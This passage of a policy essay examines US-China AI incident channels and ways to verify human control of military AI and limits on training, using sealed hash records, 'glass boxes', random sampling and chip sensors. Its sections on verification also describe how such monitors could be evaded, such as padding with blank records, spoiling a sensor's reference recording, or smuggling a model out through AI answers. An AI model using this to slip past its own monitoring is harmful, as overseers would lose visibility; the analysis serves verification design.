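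A duty to reply matters in practice between the United States and China. Elmgren and Koh recall in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001. Calls on the telephone link between the defence ministries need 48 hours' notice, and China left the link unused when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023.

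### Competing designs

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, published their design after the Beijing summit but before the governments announced theirs. They propose a voluntary line for sharing urgent technical facts, with routine messages to keep it working. Officials would not use it to assign blame or exchange intelligence. Elmgren and Koh would put it in civilian agencies because political disputes easily disrupt military contacts. In one version, the State Department would lead on the American side, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main office for testing advanced models. China's foreign ministry would work with the country's internet regulator.

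One definition of an incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A runaway cyberattack fits this definition. A drone that killed one sailor by mistake might not, because the response needed would not be large-scale. A commander who switched off an approval step would not qualify either, since the software would be working as ordered. So a channel can be well designed for accidents but have almost no bearing on a promise of human control.

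Godek and Elmgren propose a standing AI Risk and Incident Dialogue with a wider brief. The two sides would use it to develop shared definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notices, and review incidents. It would have civilian and military subgroups, while existing defence channels would handle military AI "in the physical world". Of the published designs, this is the most useful for checking conduct, because a review after an accident lets each side ask why a weapon fired.

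| Arrangement | Who runs it | What it carries | Duty to send or reply | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (1987) | State Department and Russian defence ministry | Treaty notices and occasional urgent messages | Treaties require many of the notices | Nuclear at first, later others |
| Maritime agreement (1998) | The two militaries | Reviews of encounters at sea and in the air | Regular meetings, which either side can skip | Ships and aircraft |
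| Elmgren and Koh's channel | Civilian agencies | Technical facts about urgent AI incidents | None | Not its purpose |
| Godek and Elmgren's dialogue | A coordinating group with civilian and military subgroups | Definitions, routine information, notices and reviews | For the two sides to agree | Yes, through defence channels |
| Channel announced in September 2026 | Not public | AI or "SI" incidents | Not public | Not public |

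In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) objects that the nuclear model assumes a government knows what it is reporting. Moscow knew when it moved a missile, but private companies build the most advanced AI, and the US government learned of some recent hacking incidents only because the companies told it. She concludes that a reporting channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. The objection is strong for commercial models but weaker for weapons, since an army usually knows when its own drone has hit the wrong target, though it may have to ask a supplier why.

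Staffing is a problem in both capitals. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the officials who can test models are not the ones who can make decisions. CAISI has no power over what companies release, and in April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days. The Asia Society thinks the 2024 Geneva channel lapsed mainly because generalists from the White House and State Department ran it, with no institution that had both technical skill and authority. Trump's election surely mattered too, but a channel with a permanent staff would have been harder to let lapse.

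The case for civilian hosts seems sound for stolen models and runaway cyberattacks. For weapons, the Norwegian rocket incident suggests that an officer with access to the operations centres also has to be on duty wherever the line ends. Elmgren and Koh themselves point out that the deputy director of the American risk reduction centre is a serving senior officer.

### What a warning can show

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the September arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Each government decides what it reports through the channel. A government that had let software approve its strikes would have no reason to report that, and the channel gives the other government no right to ask for records or visit a unit.

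A warning about an incident can provide evidence about the sender's weapons. If Beijing reported that a drone had lost its radio link and attacked the wrong boat, Washington would learn that this type of drone can attack without a link. Beijing would hesitate to send the message for that reason. A government might also describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction, so the receiver would want to compare the message with its own radar tracks and intercepts. If a sender's reports repeatedly match what the receiver observed, the receiver has some reason to trust the reports it can't check.

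Silence on an incident channel is harder to interpret than a message. It is most informative when the receiver has seen an accident of a kind both sides agreed to report and no message arrives. Interpreting silence this way requires an agreed reporting threshold and a line that both sides test often enough to rule out a technical fault.

A long period without incident reports could be evidence of concealment even if no accident is known. Suppose the US Navy's drone ships have three reportable failures a year. If a Chinese fleet failed at the same average rate, and the failures were independent, the chance of a year with none would be *e*⁻³, or about 5 percent. Several years without a report would suggest that Beijing was hiding failures, unless its ships spent less time at sea or nobody was recording them.

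### Inspection and military secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) describes a problem for governments that want more than warnings. A state will limit its weapons only if it can tell whether its rival is cheating, so the rival must allow some inspection of its forces. But inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also reveal where those forces are weak, which the inspecting state could exploit in a war.

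A deal is possible only if a government can be open enough to reveal any cheating without the exposure harming it more than the agreement benefits it. Coe and Vaynman argue that revealing cheating usually requires too much openness, which would explain why states so often arm when both would save money by stopping. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed weapons inspectors partly because it feared that what they learned would help its enemies attack it. The fear was reasonable, since American intelligence used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services.

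Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extended the argument to technology with civilian uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a closer look exposes more that has nothing to do with the agreement when the technology is deeply built in. Cooperation is hardest when both are true. Long-range missiles are a fairly easy case on both counts.

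Military AI looks like one of the worst cases for inspection. The same processor can run a crop survey or a target search, so inspectors would have to examine the software. If they learned how a program recognises tanks, their own army could disguise its tanks. The program may also share servers with war plans and intelligence reports. Exposure would probably hurt China more, since it relies more on secrecy to protect its nuclear force.

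The argument that inspections reveal too much is weaker where inspectors can check something narrow. To verify a promise to build drones without target-finding sensors, they would examine the airframe and electronics, which exposes much less than examining the software would. Similarly, covers used under New START let inspectors count warheads without studying them, and tamper-evident logs might offer comparable protection when inspectors check approvals. A demonstration with invented targets also protects the real target library, but it proves less.

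For nuclear launch authority, written declarations about who can give a valid order seem feasible, but visits do not. Few systems are involved and they have no civilian counterpart, so inspectors would have little to search. However, those systems are among each country's most closely guarded secrets, and a map of how orders travel would help an enemy block those orders.

Perry World House gives two further reasons for doubt. Much military AI comes from commercial products whose standards and testing practices are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a classified programme. It also argues that people overstate how quickly an agreement would go out of date, because armies absorb new technology over years rather than months. These points help with describing a system, but they don't give an inspector a way to see how a unit routinely uses it.

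### How ambitious should the talks be?

CNAS argues for military talks that go beyond the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons to cover conventional ones. It asks what should happen when one country's autonomous ship collides with another's, or when an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target. It replies to critics that diplomacy can deliver firm warnings as well as concessions, and that the United States, which has published its own policy, can argue for responsible conduct without giving up capabilities. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports expert proposals that go further, with red lines around nuclear systems and human control over consequential cyberattacks.

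CNAS calls military AI the "most tractable" of the AI issues because both countries want to avoid an accidental war. Coe and Vaynman's argument is a reason to doubt this for inspections, but not for incident procedures, since officers can agree on what to do after a collision without showing each other their software.

Those who prefer an exchange of technical practice would start with the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment compares tests for extreme risks to the crash tests cars undergo before sale. It notes that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results of Shanghai AI Lab's evaluations similar to his company's. Bessent's agenda is close to this, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited, non-sensitive technical information. Such exchanges would reveal few secrets and could produce the shared vocabulary that the official texts lack.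 But even if a model passes every test for dangerous knowledge, a military unit can still use it to choose targets that nobody reviews.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks and crisis channels but opposes enforceable limits. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China* warns that the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty and the ban on biological weapons also began with talks. Japan abandoned the naval limits in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union secretly violated the biological weapons ban. Neither agreement provided for routine inspections, so the two cases are strong evidence against limits that nobody can check but much weaker evidence against limits that come with checks. R Street mainly worries about a cap on American AI companies, which a rule about who approves a strike need not include.

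Others propose starting with small steps and building on them. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends renewed talks on nuclear risk, alongside a working group that starts with easy information sharing and progresses to deeper cooperation. In Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Jake Sullivan argues that nothing can replace direct talks between governments, even if they are "quite modest at first". On the Chinese side, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) also favours practical cooperation alongside competition.

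Starting small makes sense, and the risk reduction centres grew that way, but it matters which teams meet first. If only the trade teams meet, they may become very good at comparing tests of commercial models without ever extending that work to the armed forces. The maritime talks are a better place for a first military question, because the officers who attend them already review real encounters. In Shanghai, the two delegations exchanged ideas on topics for their 2027 working group. They could add crewless ships to those topics and ask each navy to state in writing whether a person must approve before such a ship opens fire.

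## Technical records of human control

If each navy answered that question in writing, the other would know its rule but not whether crews follow it. To show that they do, a navy would need records of individual decisions, but these contain details it would never show a rival, such as what its sensors can detect and how fast its officers react. Cryptography can partly solve this problem. A state can fix the contents of a record on the day of an attack, keep the record secret, and prove years later that the contents have not changed.

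### Sealing a record

The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a computer file into a short string of characters called a hash. A common hash function, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, whether the file holds one sentence or two hours of video. Anyone with the file can compute its hash almost instantly, and changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash.

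Suppose a Chinese operator approves a drone strike at 14:02. The army stores the record of the approval and sends Washington only its hash, which reveals nothing about the strike. A year later, Beijing hands over the record at Washington's request, and American officials compute its hash. If it matches the one they received, nobody has changed the record since then. Cryptographers call the original hash a commitment because it prevents Beijing from substituting a different record.

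If the army hashes the whole record at once, it has to reveal all of it to prove any part. It can instead hash the time, location, video and approval separately, then hash the four results together. Beijing could then reveal the time and the approval but keep the location secret. An American analyst could still guess short entries by hashing "approved", "not approved" and every minute of the day until something matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

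### The glass box

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) applied this idea to a possible treaty banning autonomous weapons. Gubrud and Altmann wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, so they proposed checking individual attacks afterwards. *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud, 2014) argued that this makes a rule requiring human control easier to verify than a ban on the weapons themselves.

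In one proposed scheme, the operator's console saves the video and data shown to the operator, the operator's commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Those codes might be stored in physical keys that the two people carry and the weapon needs to work. A camera films the operator's hands and screen, and the state keeps the recording. The main record is the part that ends with the orders to select and attack the target.

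Gubrud and Altmann propose a small device on the operator's console. When the operator gives the order to use force, the device would hash the record of that event and note the time. They call it a "glass box", as opposed to a black box, because everyone would know how its hardware and software work. The hash and the time together would form a "use of force identifier". Inspectors from an international organisation would visit periodically, check that the boxes worked, and copy the identifiers into a central store. A spy who broke into the store could not learn what the records contain, because the identifiers would be only "strings of gibberish".

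The weapon also carries a glass box. When the weapon launches a missile or fires a gun, the box detects it, records the time and hashes the weapon's data. The console also sends its identifier to the weapon over their communications link. If the weapon's box holds an identifier with a time earlier than the shot, the weapon was in contact with a registered console where somebody had already given the order. If the organisation has good reason to suspect that a weapon attacked on its own, it asks the weapon's owner for the record of that attack. The owner then discloses as much of the record as the inquiry needs.

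Gubrud and Altmann admit that proving a particular person gave the command is difficult. The video of the operator's hands helps, though less than it would have in 2013, because software can now generate convincing fakes. A forger would still have to produce the fake within moments of each attack, before the glass box sealed the record.

Even when a person did give the command, they may have done so by reflex, because people readily defer to a machine's advice. An opened record could at least show how long the target was on the screen before the operator approved it, but not how often the operator rejects targets, because the scheme seals only records of attacks. To prove that its officers sometimes refuse, an army would also have to seal records of the proposals they turned down.

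No government seems to have adopted the scheme, and it depends on on-site inspections, which the United States and China do not have. The two countries could exchange hashes directly, without an international organisation. But if no foreign inspector had examined the glass boxes, an army could feed them false records.

Sealing would still stop a government from rewriting a record later. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the Pentagon first said that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The ship's own data tapes showed it climbing, and American investigators corrected the account within weeks. Iran had to trust the US Navy that nobody had edited the tapes. If Iran or a neutral country had received a hash of the tapes that morning, it could have checked them for later edits.

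### What a sample of 100 can find

If an army opened every record, it would expose its whole way of fighting, so the other side would have to accept a sample. Gubrud suggested that a treaty might supplement inquiries into suspicious attacks with a quota of random inspections.

Suppose an army seals the records of 1,000 attacks, and in 20 of them the weapon attacked without approval. Inspectors pick 100 records at random. The chance that the first is clean is 980 in 1,000. If it is, the chance that the second is clean is 979 in 999, and so on down to 881 in 901 for the hundredth. Multiplying the hundred fractions gives a probability of 0.12 that all the records picked are clean, so the probability of finding at least one violation is about 0.88. If there was only one violation, the probability of finding it is 0.10, since the inspectors open a tenth of the records. The table gives the probabilities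 for other cases.

| Records opened, out of 1,000 | 1 violation | 5 violations | 20 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 300 | 0.30 | 0.83 | more than 0.99 |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a violation, inspectors would need to open about 140 records if there were 20 violations, but 950 if there was only one. Sampling is therefore better at finding repeated violations, such as a unit skipping approval whenever it is busy, than a single decisive breach. However, the victim of a serious attack would usually know about it and could request the record by the time of the attack. Both methods would be too late in the case of a nuclear launch.

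Checking a much larger archive for false records does not require a much larger sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), which proposes sealing the traffic of data centres, gives the probability that *k* random checks find at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks find at least one 96 percent of the time, whether the archive holds a million records or a billion.

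The arithmetic is valid only if the army cannot influence which records are drawn. Cankaya and colleagues use a "coin-flip protocol" for a similar purpose, and it would work here too. Each side picks a secret number and commits to it, both reveal their numbers, and a computer combines them to choose the records. Neither side can steer the result, because each commits before seeing the other's number.

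The army must also open every record drawn. A sample of 100 would contain two of the 20 violations on average. If the army could refuse to open even five records on grounds of secrecy, it could almost always hide all the violations in the sample, so an exemption for sensitive operations would defeat the check. It would be better to let the army delay opening a sensitive record, or show it only to a neutral examiner.

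The number of hashes is also sensitive, since it shows how often an army attacks. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) suggests sending commitments in daily or weekly bundles. The army can hash its records in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For about 1,000 records, this takes ten rounds. To open one record later, the army supplies the record and the ten hashes that connect it to the final hash.

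An army could also hide how many real records it has by mixing in blank ones. If it added 3,000 blanks to 1,000 real records, a sample of 100 would find at least one of the 20 violations with a probability of only about 0.40. Inspectors would have to open 400 records to raise the probability back to 0.88. That seems acceptable, since about 300 of the 400 would be blank and would reveal nothing.

### Attacks that nobody recorded

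Inspectors cannot find an unrecorded attack by sampling records. If the 20 unapproved attacks came from drones without glass boxes, every sealed record would be accurate, and the inspectors would find none of those attacks however many records they opened.

Gubrud and Altmann proposed closing this gap by registering every remotely operated weapon and fitting each one with its own box. This suits an aircraft that fires a missile and returns to base, but many drones now in use, such as the Harpy, destroy themselves in the attack and would destroy the box too. Jamming could also make a lawful attack look unapproved, because a drone that loses its link after an operator has approved the target may never receive the identifier.

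The other side would then have to compare the hashes with attacks it had observed itself. If Washington could give the times of 50 Chinese strikes and Beijing had deposited identifiers for only 46 of them, Beijing would have to explain the other four. It might blame broken equipment, which could be true for four strikes, but would be much harder to believe if most of the missing records came from one unit.

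Harack and colleagues also doubt that a drone operating alone for months could store the full record of what it did. The army could keep the data at a base instead, but then outsiders would have more reason to ask whether it came from the drone. Harack and colleagues still think a logging scheme needs no speculative technology, only some changes to how armies handle data.

The main obstacle seems to be deciding who examines an opened record. Human examiners would learn about an army's equipment and methods, which is the usual conflict between openness and security. Ideally, software in a neutral data centre would check the records and report only whether they complied, but legal requirements are very hard to turn into a program. A simple rule, such as "an operator's command came before the shot", would be much easier to automate than a rule about adequate judgment.

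A state might agree to open its records only after a war, or several years later. Harack and colleagues think that even late checks could deter some misuse, although other governments might trust them less. If the state sent the hashes as the events happened, it could not use the delay to rewrite its records.

### Checking chips instead of weapons

Most of the recent research on verifying AI agreements starts with computer chips. Developers train the most advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them, as they once counted missiles. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Running the finished model is called inference.

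*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early scheme for checking limits on training. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, and its owner would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the transcripts led to the snapshots, partly by repeating some of the training. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

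In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most mechanisms for verifying these agreements would need years of development, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. For example, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in. One of their more promising ideas is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still run finished models but could not efficiently train a very large one together.

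Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combined the options into six layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use external devices that either intercept data passing between chips or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Each layer should be able to detect a large violation by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to hide one. The people-based layers need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect states could get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress on them.

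Since then, researchers have tested some of the physical measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used 930 genuine and 680 adversarial recordings from an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) reports that their software could tell training from other work by the current the chip drew, with 97 percent accuracy on unfamiliar families of models. Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 percent in a similar project using activity readings from nine types of chip, but their detection rate fell to 43 percent when the work was disguised in one particular way.

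Kimpson used a different approach that needs no examples of cheating. He clamped a sensor to the power supply of an H200 and trained a program on the permitted work so that it would flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained hidden training. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

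These are strong results for one chip running a small model. But the method depends on a recording that contains only the permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make that recording, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Kimpson also did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

Cankaya and colleagues' design would keep sealed records of the data entering and leaving a data centre. A device on every cable into or out of the centre would hash all the data passing through. Inspectors could later demand the data behind any hash, and a secure facility would check it without showing it to them. Neither government would have to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the optical fibre would let each side watch what the other's equipment sent.

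Nobody has built the device yet. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. They also calculate that an operator could still hide data in the AI's answers. In the worst case, an operator at a very large data centre could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days.

| Method | What it measures | Main assumption | Readiness in December 2026 |
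|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's chip logs | Samples of the weights in a chip's memory | Governments can track the chips, and owners cannot tamper with the logs | Design |
| Site inspections | Number and location of chips | Governments admit inspectors | Usable now with consent |
| Kimpson's current sensor | Electric current that a chip draws | The operator cannot touch the sensor or spoil the reference recording | Laboratory test on one chip |
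| Cankaya and colleagues' network device | Hashes of data entering and leaving a data centre | No other route out of the building | Design, with most components on the market |
| Gubrud and Altmann's glass box | Whether a command came before an attack | Every weapon carries a working box | Outline from 2013 |

Harack and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. Neither the United States nor China seems to have begun such a programme. They were much more pessimistic about weapons, rating the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" at the time and still "limited" after five years of serious effort.

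### Why use is harder to check than training

Most of these chip methods were designed to detect very large computations. Baker and colleagues deal with work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. A weapon needs far less computation. A small image-recognition model might perform 10 billion arithmetic operations per frame of video, or 300 billion a second at 30 frames a second. One high-end AI chip can perform roughly 1,000 trillion a second, more than 3,000 times as many. Baker and colleagues note that when measurements rely on sampling and approximation, a violation this small may be indistinguishable from statistical noise.

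Training such a model also takes little computing power. Shavit says his framework does not cover small-scale training, which people can often do on consumer hardware, so it would miss harms such as image-recognition models for terrorists' drones. The framework also cannot stop anyone from copying a finished model's weights and running them elsewhere. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check compliance with limits on large models specialised for military purposes, but add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications.

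The main difficulty, which better sensors would not remove, is that the same model can be used to advise an operator or to make the decision. Suppose a model identifies a tank in a video frame with 94 percent confidence. In one drone the result goes to an operator's screen, and in another it goes straight to the weapon. The model in both drones has the same weights, was trained on the same data and computers, and would get the same score on any test. A promise of human control concerns what happens after the model produces its result.

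The monitor in Kimpson's experiment raises an alarm when a chip that should be running finished models starts training one. An army that let software approve its strikes would only be running finished models, so the current would look normal. Scher and Thiergart's slow connections have the same limitation because they are designed not to restrict inference, the running of finished models. Scher and Thiergart call inference difficult to monitor because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model.

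The network device would do little better. Cankaya and colleagues are most confident about stopping the removal of large amounts of data, and less so about secret computations with very short results. An approval, "yes" or "no", takes only a single bit. Inspectors of data centres could also repeat a computation to check its output, but they cannot rerun an officer's decision.

Harack and colleagues also consider checking the weapon itself. A state could prove which AI model a drone carried, and special hardware could stop the drone from swapping models after the inspection, but that hardware would also block the software updates that armies depend on. A state could instead show that the onboard AI has no electronic path to the trigger. That would rule out a drone that attacks entirely by itself, though a computer elsewhere could still send the order to fire.

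Chip-based checks could still help with some military promises. Two governments might agree that a headquarters' data centre could run only models that had passed certain tests, and the proposed hardware could show which model was running. Armies would not want foreign inspectors in such a building, so Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centres in containers, which an army could keep at undisclosed locations. Even if that worked, inspectors would know which model had drafted an attack plan but not whether an officer had read it.

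The people-based layers of verification may carry over better than the technical ones to checking how military AI is used. Baker and colleagues doubt that whistleblowers would expose small-scale AI projects, because so few people need to know about them. But if a drone unit stopped asking operators to approve targets, every operator in it would know. Soldiers who report to a foreign government risk prison or worse, however, so neither side could rely on them to do so.

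### Whether partial checks are worth having

A determined government could get round any of these checks. Gubrud replies that they don't have to be perfect, because the risk of exposure only has to outweigh a military benefit that he calls "uncertain and hypothetical". On average, a government gains by cheating if the benefit is larger than the harm it would suffer from exposure multiplied by the probability of exposure. If that probability is 0.88, cheating is a net loss when the harm is more than about 1.14 times the benefit. If it is 0.10, the harm has to be more than ten times the benefit.

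Sealed records also make cheating harder. An army would have to keep weapons off the register, or forge a convincing record within moments of every unapproved attack, and everyone involved would have to stay silent. If an opened record showed a violation, the government would find it hard to deny because the record would be its own, whereas Beijing could dismiss the American evidence of hacking as fabricated.

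Two parts of Gubrud's argument have weakened since 2014. The military benefit is no longer hypothetical, because a drone that can finish an attack by itself is useful wherever the enemy jams radio links. Gubrud and Altmann also expected that powerful autonomous weapons would need large test programmes, which are hard to hide. That may still be true of a swarm designed to attack warships, but it is much less true of a cheap drone with a commercial processor, such as the Russian V2U. The consequences of exposure are also uncertain, since breaking a political commitment brings no legal penalty.

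The reply still seems right for routine strikes, where violations would be frequent enough to show up in a sample and the gain from each would be small. It fails for a surprise attack that could decide a war, because the gain might exceed any penalty and the inquiry would come too late.

Either military could start making its records tamper-evident without the other's consent. If the Pentagon hashed the targeting records that the Senate's draft defence bill would require, and deposited one combined hash a day with a neutral country, it could later show that nobody had since altered its records from the years before an agreement.
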